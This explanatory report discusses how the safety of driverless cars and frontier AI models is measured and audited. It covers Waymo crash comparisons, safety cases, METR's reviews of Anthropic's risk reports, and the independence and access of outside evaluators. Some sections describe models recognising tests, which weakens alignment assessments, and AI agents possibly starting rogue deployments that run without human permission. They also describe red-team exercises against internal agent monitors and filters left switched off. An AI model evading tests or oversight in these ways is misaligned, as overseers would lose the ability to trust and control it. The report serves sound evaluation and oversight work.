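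The reports need cleaning before anyone can count them. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that 3,031 reports of crashes on public roads described only 2,668 separate incidents. In 791 crashes, tow trucks removed only the automated car, compared with 159 in which they removed the other vehicle. Jang attributes this to operators' policy of towing any car that can't resume driving itself, even if the damage is slight. Towing is therefore not a reliable sign of a severe crash.

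Exposure-adjusted studies divide the number of crashes by the miles driven and compare the result with the crash rate of human drivers. Lin and colleagues consider these studies stronger evidence for comparisons, but the results apply only to roads and conditions like those studied. The studies also require mileage figures, which few companies publish.

### How many miles without a death?

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they kill no more people per mile than human drivers do. In 2013, American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher, driverless cars would have to travel about 275 million miles without a death. This figure comes from the rule of three, which here means dividing 3 by the human death rate per mile. A hundred cars driving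 day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

That requirement assumes no deaths. By the same method, one death raises it to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 578 million. Showing that driverless cars are safer than human drivers takes far more miles. If their true death rate were 20% lower, a study would need about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a 20% lower rate of reported injuries, which are about 70 times as common as deaths, would take 161 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove safety by test-driving alone before release.

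Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. This is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but their benchmark includes freeways and country roads, while Waymo's comparison covers city streets. Waymo considers its mileage too low for a statistically significant comparison of deaths alone, so it reports deaths together with serious injuries.

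### Waymo's comparisons with human drivers

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2023) covers Waymo's first 7.14 million driverless miles: 5.34 million in Phoenix, 1.76 million in San Francisco and about 47,000 in Los Angeles. The cars used roads with speed limits up to 50 miles per hour, but not freeways, and avoided heavy rain and thick fog. The human benchmark came from police records of passenger vehicle crashes on surface streets in the same counties, weighted by Waymo's mileage in each.

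Waymo's newest figures include Austin and Atlanta but still cover only surface streets. Waymo also adjusts the benchmark for the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

| Waymo's record | Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Humans, per million miles | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.14 million miles, to October 2023 | Reported to police | 2.1 | 4.68 | 55% (22–77%) |
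| 7.14 million miles, to October 2023 | Any injury | 0.6 | 2.80 | 80% (44–96%) |
| 271.3 million miles, to June 2026 | Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% (79–85%) |
| 271.3 million miles, to June 2026 | Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% (77–85%) |
| 271.3 million miles, to June 2026 | Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% (85–99%) |

Waymo shows its newest intervals as graphs. The intervals in the table are approximations calculated from Waymo's crash counts, treating the human crash rates as exact.

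The first study's injury result was based on four crashes. Kusano and colleagues had reported a rate equivalent to three in an earlier version, and the extra crash changed the reduction from 85% to 80%. The newest injury result is based on about 183 crashes, so one more would barely change it. The result for serious injuries and deaths is still based on only three crashes, compared with about 58 expected at the human rate.

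The percentages also vary between cities, mostly because human injury rates do. Waymo's injury rate was 90% below the human rate in San Francisco and 71% below it in Phoenix. But Waymo's own rates in the two cities were similar, at 0.67 and 0.56 per million miles, while the human rates were 6.71 and 1.95.

### Which human drivers?

The choice of benchmark can reverse the result. These comparisons all cover Waymo's early driving in San Francisco and include crashes with only minor damage. Waymo's crash rate varies because the studies covered different periods and counted parked cars differently.

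| Human benchmark | Humans, per million miles | Waymo, per million miles | Waymo's rate compared with humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes reported to police, whole country | 4.10 | 16.5 | 4 times as high |
| San Francisco police records, adjusted for unreported crashes | 10.5 | 16.5 | 57% higher |
| Ride-hail drivers' crashes, from state regulatory data | 15.5 | 14.1 | 9% lower |
| Ride-hail cars fitted with recording equipment | 64.9 | 19.4 | 70% lower |

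The national comparison reproduces a 2024 finding by Cummings. Kusano and colleagues reject that finding because it compares every scrape involving a Waymo with only those human crashes serious enough to be reported to the police. They are right about the mismatch, but the benchmark most favourable to Waymo has a similar flaw in the other direction, because it includes events such as hitting a kerb without damaging the car. The 57% figure is also uncertain, with an interval from 1% lower to 137% higher. Injuries and airbag deployments give a fairer comparison because their definitions match more closely between the Waymo and human data.

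The third row comes from Chen and Shladover (2024), *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*. They also found that driverless cars from Cruise, a rival company, crashed about four times as often as Waymo's in the same city. Waymo's record is therefore poor evidence about other companies' cars.

Critics can also object that the average human driver is too easy to beat, because the average includes drunk drivers and old cars. Waymo replies that it wants to know how its service changes current road safety, and that nobody has reliable figures for the miles driven by sober, attentive people. A study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re partly answers the objection. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims over 25.3 million miles than all human drivers,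 and 90% fewer than people driving the newest cars. The age of the cars therefore explains little of the difference, but the effect of drunk driving remains unknown.

### Missing crashes and empty cars

Many crashes by human drivers never enter police records. Kusano and colleagues use a federal estimate that 32% of crashes with injuries are not reported to police, so they divide the recorded human rate by 0.68, which raises it from 1.91 to 2.80 per million miles. The national estimate may be wrong for a particular city, but Waymo's advantage does not depend on it. Without the correction, the reduction in the first study is still 71%, with an interval of 18% to 94%, and the reduction in the newest figures is about 74%.

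Waymo's cars often travel empty between passengers, with nobody inside to injure. Jang compared the share of fairly severe crashes that caused an injury, which was 66% for human drivers, 28% for all driverless cars and 44% for driverless cars with passengers. Empty cars therefore accounted for about 42% of the gap between human drivers and driverless cars. Waymo replies that it also counts injuries to people outside its cars, and that airbags deploy even in empty cars. The reduction in airbag deployments was as large as the reduction in injuries, which is good evidence that empty cars are not the main explanation. As a rough check, raising Waymo's injury rate in the proportion Jang found would bring it to about 1.05 per million miles, still 72% below the human rate. Journeys with passengers may also differ from empty ones in other ways, such as route and time of day.

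### Roads outside the record

Waymo rightly limits its claim to the places where it operates, since it has no evidence from elsewhere. Its figures provide little evidence about driving on freeways, where it has driven too few miles for a comparison, or in snow, which its current cities rarely get. Even within those cities, the comparison with human drivers is imperfect. Crashes are more common late at night, but the human mileage data are annual averages, so Waymo cannot adjust for the time of day. It also pools data from all its software versions, which makes the results more precise but could hide a recent decline in performance.

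### A company studying its own cars

All seven people who wrote the 7.14-million-mile study worked for Waymo. The company answers that the study passed peer review, that the crash reports are public, and that anyone can download its mileage data and repeat the calculation.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, published its own analysis in *Rise of the Machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). In nearly 50 million driverless Waymo miles between 2021 and 2024, the institute counted 64 crashes that it judged a person would probably have reported to the police. That is 1.28 per million miles, 68% lower than the rate of 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than human drivers* (2026) puts the reduction in injury crashes at 81%, which is close to Waymo's own figure.

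Collision Repair Mag reports that the reduction varied by city, from 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles to 35% in San Francisco. The rate in Austin was 4% higher, but Waymo had driven only about 555,000 miles there, too few for a meaningful result.

This is strong support for Waymo's general conclusion, but it is not fully independent, because IIHS relied on Waymo's mileage data and on crash descriptions written by the operators. Jang found that such descriptions can omit a lot. The federal forms named a police agency in 512 crashes, but in 237 of these an AI classifier detected no sign in the operator's account that the crash was serious enough to report. IIHS's researchers also warn that reading every description will become impractical as fleets grow. They consider the federal system inadequate for monitoring a large expansion, according to CollisionWeek's *IIHS Finds Waymo Driverless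 Vehicles Crash 68% Less Often Than Human Drivers* (2026).

### Four ways a record can fail to support a claim

Lin and colleagues group these problems into four mismatches between the data and the claim.

- **Measure.** The recorded event is not the property in the claim. A disengagement shows that someone or something ended automated driving, but not that the car would have crashed.
- **Exposure.** The count of failures has no denominator, or the wrong one. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) gives a rate of 1.67 incidents per million autonomous miles, but warns that the incidents come from several places and the miles only from California.
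- **Domain.** The claim covers conditions that the record does not, as when someone uses results from Phoenix's surface streets to predict safety on a snowy freeway.
- **Data capture.** The two sides detect or classify failures differently. Waymo's sensors register slight contacts that two human drivers might never report. The organisation with the best data may also have an interest in the result.

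Lin and colleagues propose an "evaluation contract", in which the evaluator starts with the claim and states what evidence each of these points requires. They have not tested it, and they leave open how well it would work outside driving.

### Counting harmful chatbot conversations

Suppose a developer finds 300 harmful conversations in February and 200 in March, and claims that its chatbot has become safer. Each of the four mismatches could undermine that claim.

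The measure may be wrong if it relies on a classifier that looks for alarming words. Such a classifier would flag a nurse's harmless question about overdoses and miss calm advice to stop taking a necessary medicine. The domain may be too narrow if the developer checked only English conversations.

Exposure is harder to define for a chatbot than for a driverless car. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million conversations one month and 150 million the next, and all the extra ones are about homework. If it gives 300 harmful answers to people in distress each month, its overall failure rate falls by a third, although people in distress are no safer. A better denominator is the number of conversations in which that harm could have occurred. Even that count treats a brief exchange and a week-long conversation as equal.

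Data capture is the biggest difficulty, because a count of harms depends on the share that gets recorded. For human drivers, that share is about 68% of injury crashes, and researchers can correct for it. For chatbots it is usually unknown, because the harm may happen after the conversation ends and the user may never connect it with the advice. The share can also change. If the harm rate stayed the same but the share recorded fell from 60% one month to 40% the next, perhaps because of a new classifier, the developer's count would drop from 300 to 200. Rechecking random samples of conversations from both months with the same method would reveal a change in the classifier, but not harms that leave no trace in the conversations.

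A chatbot may also have no human benchmark. Nobody counts the bad advice people get from friends, and it isn't obvious whether to compare a chatbot with a friend, a doctor or a search engine. A benchmark is possible where people already do the same job. A clinic could have the same reviewers grade answers from its nurses and its chatbot without knowing which was which. Otherwise, the developer can compare the new version with the old one, which may show that the chatbot has improved but not that it is safer than a person.

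## How the evidence is combined into a release decision

A developer deciding whether to release a new model relies on test scores, experts' ratings, the results of attacks on the model's safeguards and experience with earlier models, because the new model has no record of use after release. A safety case is a written argument that combines such evidence to show that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Its writers start with a top claim, divide it into smaller claims and give evidence for each. They should also state the assumptions that connect the evidence to the claims.

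Safety cases are long in practice. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes one in which the team defended a few dozen small claims instead of three big ones. The team then wrote a couple of pages for each of nine pathways to harm, explaining how the evidence fitted together.

### A small safety case

Suppose a developer wants to claim that its model does not give novices material help with a dangerous task, such as growing a particular virus. It first has to define "novice" and "material help". A novice might be someone with a science degree but no training in virology. Material help might mean raising the chance of success by more than two percentage points over what novices achieve with the internet alone.

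Two arguments could support the claim. The inability argument is that the model cannot provide the help even with its safeguards removed. The safeguards argument is that novices using the product cannot get the help, even if the model can provide it.

| Branch | Smaller claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inability | The model fails at steps that novices cannot do alone | Low scores on laboratory tasks, with safeguards off | Nobody can grow the virus without help on these steps |
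| Inability | The low scores reflect the model's real limits | Scores stopped rising as testers added tools and attempts | Users will not find a better method |
| Safeguards | The filters block requests for this help | Specialists attacked them for weeks without success | Real attackers have no more skill or time |
| Safeguards | Every request goes through the filters | A list of all the ways people reach the model | The list is complete |

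The inability branch fails if novices need help that the evaluation didn't test. Perhaps the model writes poor laboratory instructions, but novices can download instructions elsewhere and only need the model to look at a photograph and explain why their cells died. The low scores would still be accurate, but they wouldn't support the claim that the model is unable to help.

The safeguards branch fails if some requests bypass the filters, as happened at Anthropic. The company uses filters, called classifiers, to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026 the classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors give feedback on the models. About 50,000 people had access. This does not show that any of them sought or received dangerous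 help, but evidence that the filters resist attack does not apply to conversations in which they were switched off.

Either branch would be enough to support the claim, so the claim can still hold if one fails. If each branch had a 10% chance of failing and the two were independent, both would fail 1% of the time. But suppose there is a 5% chance that the developer overlooked some kind of help that novices need. It would then have neither tested the model for that help nor built a filter against it, so both branches would fail. The chance that both fail rises to about 6% (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01).

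As models improve, developers can no longer argue that a model is safe because it lacks a dangerous ability. Anthropic already treats Mythos 5.1 as able to help people with basic training make known types of weapon, so its argument that the risk from that threat is acceptable depends on safeguards.

### Declaring and justifying assumptions

In *Declare and Justify* (2024), Barnett and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that regulators should require developers to publish the assumptions behind their tests and justify them to outside experts. The paper lists three such assumptions for a model that already exists.

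- **Coverage of threats.** The testers have considered every way the model could cause harm. For misuse, this means finding every route that a malicious person could find, which is hard if the attacker is a government. For a model acting on its own, it is harder still, because the model may notice routes that no human would.
- **Fit of proxy tasks.** A proxy task is a safe task that stands for a dangerous one. Failing it is reassuring only if nobody could do the dangerous task without being able to do the proxy. A single alternative route breaks the inference.
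- **Adequate elicitation.** The testers have drawn out the model's full ability. For misuse, they only need to get more from it than attackers can, for example by testing a version without safety training while the public gets monitored access. For a model acting on its own, they need to come close to its true limit, and Barnett and Thiergart did not see how anyone could show that they had.

The advantage over attackers disappears if the developer publishes the model's weights, because anyone can then remove the safety training too.

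Developers also use today's tests to decide whether to build the next model. They look for precursors, abilities that should appear before the dangerous ones, and plan to stop when they find them. This requires the same three assumptions about future threats and precursors, plus four more. The precursors must be necessary for the dangerous ability, and the gap between the two must be long enough for a test to fall within it. Evaluators must track everything that makes models better, including data and algorithms as well as computing power, and their forecasts must be accurate.

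Barnett and Thiergart thought evaluators could track these inputs if developers had to report them honestly. But they thought nobody could rigorously justify the assumptions about precursors and the gap, and that forecasters had no track record.

### Which assumptions are easier to justify now

Since 2024, outsiders have gained a better view of what drives AI progress. Anthropic gave METR, a research group, extensive non-public data for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Other people can check little of this data because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

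Developers also state more of their assumptions. In its August risk report, Anthropic explicitly claims that its threat modelling is sufficient, and it lists as a limitation that abilities could change suddenly with scale. Stating these assumptions lets critics dispute them directly, but it does not justify them.

Proxy tasks have become harder to rely on, because models keep solving them. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to set an upper limit on the model's abilities quickly, but could not. METR based its judgement that the model probably could not fully automate long research projects partly on trends from earlier models and a small amount of information from Anthropic.

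Elicitation is also harder to justify when models recognise tests. METR's (2026) main disagreement with Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 was that the model's awareness of being tested may have weakened the assessment of its alignment.

Forecasting has also become harder. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. A forecast that extended the old trend would have been too low, and dangerous abilities may now follow their precursors sooner.

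The 2024 list covers tests of ability but not safeguards, on which developers increasingly depend. Outsiders can test safeguards by attacking them. METR's *Updates* describe two such three-week exercises in 2026, on the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor AI agents inside their companies. Both exercises revealed new vulnerabilities.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In the August report, Anthropic uses eight claims to argue that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models is low. It claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Other claims concern how far monitoring and security would limit the harm.

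Anthropic gives four arguments for the claim about unnoticed misalignment, based on its experience with earlier models, its experiments with deliberately adversarial training, the way it trained the models in question, and its alignment tests. It says that two of these make such misalignment "unlikely" and the other two "somewhat unlikely", but that together they make it "very unlikely". This can be sound if the arguments are independent. If each cut the odds to a third, all four would cut them to 1/81. But the experience with earlier models presumably comes partly from similar alignment tests, so if models can recognise those tests, both arguments are weaker.

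In October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026). Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk as of July 2026, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

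METR had other reasons to think the risk was low, so it could agree with the conclusion without trusting the argument. An argument that the risk is low deserves confidence only if the same methods would probably have led to a different conclusion had the risk been high. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Anthropic's methods lead to a rating of "low" 95% of the time when the risk is low and 80% of the time when it is high. A reader who was 80% sure that the risk was low should become only about 83% sure after reading the report.

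METR's reason for agreeing is also temporary, because it would not hold for a more capable model. The case would then depend on alignment training and safeguards, which METR found less persuasive. Readers of the public version may be too optimistic about them. Anthropic withheld examples from that version that led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

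The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could check the report's reasoning but not test Anthropic's models. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions during the company's checks.

An earlier review shows more clearly how a conclusion can still stand when the argument for it is weak. In February, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. Most of the relevant tests had become too easy for models, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff, according to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. Even 16 clear answers of "no" would be compatible with 17% of similar staff thinking "yes". METR (2026) criticised the sample size, the framing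 of the questions and the coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

On that evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic. It agreed because of evidence that emerged after Opus 4.6 was released, including METR's own test results and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

### Thresholds and safety margins

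The safety margin is the distance between a developer's threshold and the point at which the model would become dangerous. Suppose experts think a model scoring 60% on a set of tasks could substantially help a novice. If the score has a margin of error of 5 points, and users may find prompts and tools that add another 10, the developer should act at 45%.

If the developer is still training the model, it also has to allow for progress before the next test. With scores rising 4 points a month and a test every three months, the threshold falls to 33%. If scores rise twice as fast and the developer still tests every three months, the threshold falls to 21%.

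Because of this margin, a model can cross a threshold while the risk is still low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that Anthropic's models as of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Five days later, in a filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on observations of current models.

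A late warning uses up the time the margin was meant to provide. If the July models crossed the threshold, Anthropic took almost four months to acknowledge it.

### Who decides, and when a decision lapses

Anthropic sets its thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it describes as a voluntary framework. Three new versions took effect between 29 April and 8 July 2026, and the August report lists updated thresholds for automated research and new biological and chemical weapons. A company may have good reasons to correct a badly chosen threshold, but it could also change one to avoid crossing it. The record of a release decision should therefore state which version applied and explain any change made after the scores were known.

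The policy no longer commits Anthropic to stop on its own if it cannot show that the risk is acceptable. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, criticised the company for abandoning that commitment. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Flexibility is useful when a rule turns out to be badly written, but without the commitment, Anthropic can go ahead with a release even if a reviewer calls the argument inadequate.

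It helps to have different people write and review the safety argument. Two other Anthropic researchers reviewed the argument in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), and METR reviewed it from outside the company. Whoever makes the final decision should also record which objections they rejected and why.

The pilot report's conclusion was that the risk was "very low, but not fully negligible". As METR (2025) noted, Anthropic applied this assessment to future models too, within a specified scope. Such a scope saves the developer from rewriting the case after every small update, but it also needs an end. Developers already retest when they change a system. A release decision should also lapse when one of its assumptions fails, even if the model is exactly the same:

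- Someone gets a higher score from the model than the testers did, by an amount larger than the safety margin.
- Attackers defeat a safeguard, or staff discover that it does not cover every route to the model.
- An incident reveals a kind of harm that the developer had not considered.
- A new model falls outside the scope that the developer wrote down.
- The review date passes without a new decision.

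The developer also has to decide beforehand what happens when a release decision lapses, such as a return to limited access. It cannot recall weights that people have downloaded, so a decision to publish weights needs a larger margin.

### Who should have to prove what?

Critics object that this approach puts the burden of proof on the wrong people. If a developer releases a model unless a test shows that it is dangerous, those who fear harm have to produce the evidence, even though the developer has the model, the data and most of the experts. A test that finds nothing may then make the release look legitimate. Barnett and Thiergart point out that developers tacitly assume a model is probably safe to deploy if evaluators cannot get it to do well on proxy tasks.

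METR's review of the February report gives the critics some support. METR agreed partly because nobody had publicly reported Opus 4.6 automating a key field. That evidence was available only because Anthropic had already released the model.

Defenders of testing reply that imperfect tests are better than none. They can cite Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic withheld from general release after tests showed how well it could attack software. Without the tests, Anthropic would have had less reason to withhold it.

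Whether the reply works depends on what the developer would have done without the test. Suppose 10 of 100 models are dangerous, and a test identifies six of them without flagging any safe ones. Of the 94 models that pass, four are dangerous. If the developer would otherwise have released all 100, the test cuts the number of dangerous releases from ten to four. If the developer would otherwise have waited for stronger evidence before releasing any, but now releases every model that passes, the test raises the number from zero to four.

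Leading developers now release models every few months, so abandoning the tests would probably make things worse. But the critics are right that a pass is weak evidence of safety. A bad result should be enough to tighten restrictions, while a good one should loosen them only if the developer has justified the assumptions behind it.

Barnett and Thiergart go further and would halt development of high-risk systems unless the assumptions held with very high probability, though they would keep the tests. They thought nobody could yet justify several of these assumptions for models acting on their own, so their rule would have stopped work on any system that regulators classed as high-risk because it acted on its own. Society would lose the benefits of those systems, including any that were safe. That loss is easier to justify when the risk is a catastrophe than when it is a harm that people could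 detect early and reverse.

Moving the burden to developers also requires claims that someone can check. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that companies' current safety claims are too vague to verify or disprove, and that companies and outside investigators first need to produce and publish far more concrete evidence. METR has proposed that developers work with it to answer questions about whether training may be hiding evidence of worse misalignment, whether AI agents inside the company could cause serious harm without being caught, and how much AI is speeding up the development of more capable models.

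## Outside evaluators: independence, access and proof of what was tested

A developer that has to justify its safety claims to outsiders usually chooses those outsiders, decides what they can examine and negotiates what they may publish. An outside evaluator's report deserves more trust than the developer's own only if the evaluator was free to reach an unwelcome conclusion. Readers also need some assurance that the evaluator tested the same system people use.

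### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Some of the strongest evidence on auditors' independence comes from factories in Gujarat, India. Since 1996, the state has required heavily polluting plants to submit yearly reports by outside auditors, who measure emissions on three visits. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could audit the same plant for only three years in a row, and could lose their certification for false reports. But the plants chose the auditors and paid them, usually about 24,000 rupees. A proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were probably not taking all the samples.

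Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change the system for a random half of 473 plants. They made four changes:

1. They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. They paid every auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, so a plant could not reward a favourable report.
3. Independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, typically about ten days later.
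4. In the second year, auditors whose readings best matched the repeat readings earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit, often placing them just below it. The changes cut false reports of compliance by 80%, to about 6%. The plants then reduced their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, made the largest cuts.

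Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

The experiment cannot show which change mattered most, because the researchers introduced them all together. They argue that the changes reinforce each other. A plant could still bribe a randomly assigned auditor if nobody re-checked the work, and a reputation for leniency would still win auditors business if plants could choose them. Re-checks also need a large penalty to deter cheating. If skipping the samples saves an auditor 20,000 rupees and one audit in five is re-checked, cheating pays unless getting caught costs more than 100,000 rupees, which is over twice the fee for an audit. Most of that penalty has to come from the threat of losing future work.

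AI evaluations are harder to check than pollution audits, because a second team can measure a chimney's emissions but cannot measure "catastrophic risk" in the same way. A second evaluator can repeat a particular AI test only if the developer keeps the same version of the model available. In Gujarat, certifying and rotating auditors did not prevent false pollution reports while the plants chose and paid their auditors, and there is no obvious reason these measures would work better in AI.

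### OpenAI and FrontierMath

In November 2024, Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them, while no earlier model had solved more than 2%. The same day, Epoch disclosed that OpenAI had funded the benchmark.

OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It could see all the problems and solutions except 50 solutions that Epoch held back for independent testing. OpenAI had verbally agreed with Epoch not to train on the material. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know about OpenAI's role. Epoch said its contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership until around o3's launch, and that it should have negotiated harder.

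OpenAI reported the score, and it had also paid for the test, held most of the answers and controlled when the public learned of its involvement. None of this shows that OpenAI misused the problems. Disclosure at the start would have let readers discount the score, and the held-back problems gave Epoch a way to check it. The released version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025. That version was not the model OpenAI had tested the previous December, Epoch used a newer set of problems, and OpenAI may have used more computation.

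### How much an evaluator can see

An honest evaluator can still miss a danger if it has too little access. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) distinguish between access to the model, information about it and time to test it. They define three levels that combine the first two.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | What it adds | When it might be enough |
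|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: the evaluator sends prompts and reads the outputs, sometimes with the model's reasoning | Minimal | Basic checks for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| AL2 | Grey-box: the evaluator also sees some internals, such as word probabilities | Substantial | Better elicitation and more targeted tests | A significant jump in ability |
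| AL3 | White-box: the evaluator can examine all the internals and train the model further | Comprehensive | Probably the most accurate assessment of risk | A step-change in ability, or a release that depends on the result |

Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of answering a prompt with a particular dangerous sentence. A black-box evaluator would need about 30,000 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A grey-box evaluator can calculate the probability from the model's word probabilities. A white-box evaluator can also train the model or alter its internal activity, which some tests for hidden abilities and test awareness require.

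Evaluators need information about how a model was trained and tested as much as they need access to it. If they know which tests the developer ran, and on which version, they can look for problems those tests missed. Problems that were visible earlier in training may also be hidden in the finished model. *Anthropic та OpenAI хочуть впровадити оцінювачів безпеки* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian summary of TechCrunch reporting, quotes Alexander Meinke of Apollo Research, who wants evaluators to check whether a model ever tried to undermine its own alignment training. Adam Gleave of FAR.AI suggests comparing saved versions from different points in training to find when a worrying behaviour began.

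The time outside evaluators get to test a model varies from none before release to more than 20 working days. Apollo and the UK's AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A short deadline may force an evaluator to use standard tests, with no time to fix a faulty one or follow up on a surprising result.

Developers have reasons to limit access. Word probabilities can reveal a model's size and design, and an evaluator who learns how to defeat a safeguard could leak the method. One who works for several companies may carry secrets between them. Charnock and colleagues think developers can probably manage these risks as other industries do, with temporary accounts, activity logs, confidentiality agreements and secure rooms where evaluators read documents on site. They acknowledge that these measures take time from staff who may already be busy preparing a release.

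### How much assurance an audit gives

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit can give its readers.

At AAL-1, the highest level current audits reach, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At AAL-2, auditors must get more non-public information and rely less on what the company tells them, so they can also judge how the company as a whole manages risk. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

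AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible, technically or organisationally. Auditors at these levels would take even less on trust and cover the full range of a company's systems and processes. At AAL-4, they could rule out any deception large enough to change their conclusions. Today, even a careful auditor might not find out if a company hid its most capable model or deleted some of its logs.

The two sets of levels measure different things. An evaluator with a month of full white-box access to one model might learn a lot about that model but nothing about a stronger one that the company uses internally.

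### What evaluators need to keep secret

Evaluators also have reasons to keep their tests secret. A developer that learns the questions can train its model on them, and some questions about weapons would be dangerous to publish. Unannounced checks are also useful, as with the re-checks in Gujarat. But a test that nobody else can examine may have wrong answers or measure the wrong ability, and outsiders would have to trust the evaluator instead of the developer.

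An evaluator can reduce the need for trust without publishing all its test questions. It can release a few samples and let a second evaluator inspect the rest. It can also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the whole set before testing, so that others can later detect any change to the questions. Secure hardware can run the developer's model on the evaluator's questions without showing either party the other's secrets. According to Charnock and colleagues, these systems still need to become more efficient and easier to operate before companies can rely on them at scale.

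### The terms of METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) shows what an evaluator could negotiate in early 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. METR asked whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly could start small rogue deployments but could not make them highly robust against efforts to stop them.

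- **Access.** Each company gave METR its most capable internal model, including the model's raw reasoning, and non-public information about how it used and monitored AI.
- **Editorial control.** Companies saw a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve the public report. Some earlier agreements had required METR to submit reports for approval.
- **Redaction.** Companies could remove or anonymise non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged it highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.
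- **Exit.** A company could withdraw without any public notice at any point before it approved the use of its non-public information.

The exit clause is the most serious weakness. A company that expected an embarrassing result could have left, and readers cannot tell whether a fifth company joined and then left. The report is therefore evidence about the four named companies but not about the industry as a whole.

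METR also acknowledges that its need for good relationships with the companies affected its choices. It contested redactions only when it had a strong case, and it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor central to its assessment. METR stands by its conclusions, and these choices did not prevent the main one from being unflattering. But they show that an evaluator can depend on a company for access as well as money.

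By autumn, METR had negotiated a better rule on redactions. Anthropic removed much of the most informative evidence from METR's assessment of AI-accelerated research at the company, but METR had the right to disclose that evidence had been removed and whether its findings depended significantly on it. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers could not check the removed evidence, but they could tell how much of the assessment they had to take on trust.

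### Proving that the tested system is the one in use

Even a fully independent evaluation can mislead if the developer then releases a different version of the model, as Meta did with Llama 4. Meta had labelled its LMArena entry as experimental, but many readers applied the ranking to the public version. LMArena was able to add the public version to its leaderboard because Meta had published the weights. Nobody outside the company can do this with a closed model, so evaluators need other ways to check that the released model is the one they tested.

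**Version records.** The simplest way for an evaluator to show what was tested is to report the version details that developers should keep in their logs, along with the tools and filters in use. This takes little effort, but readers have to trust that the developer kept accurate records and told the evaluator about later changes.

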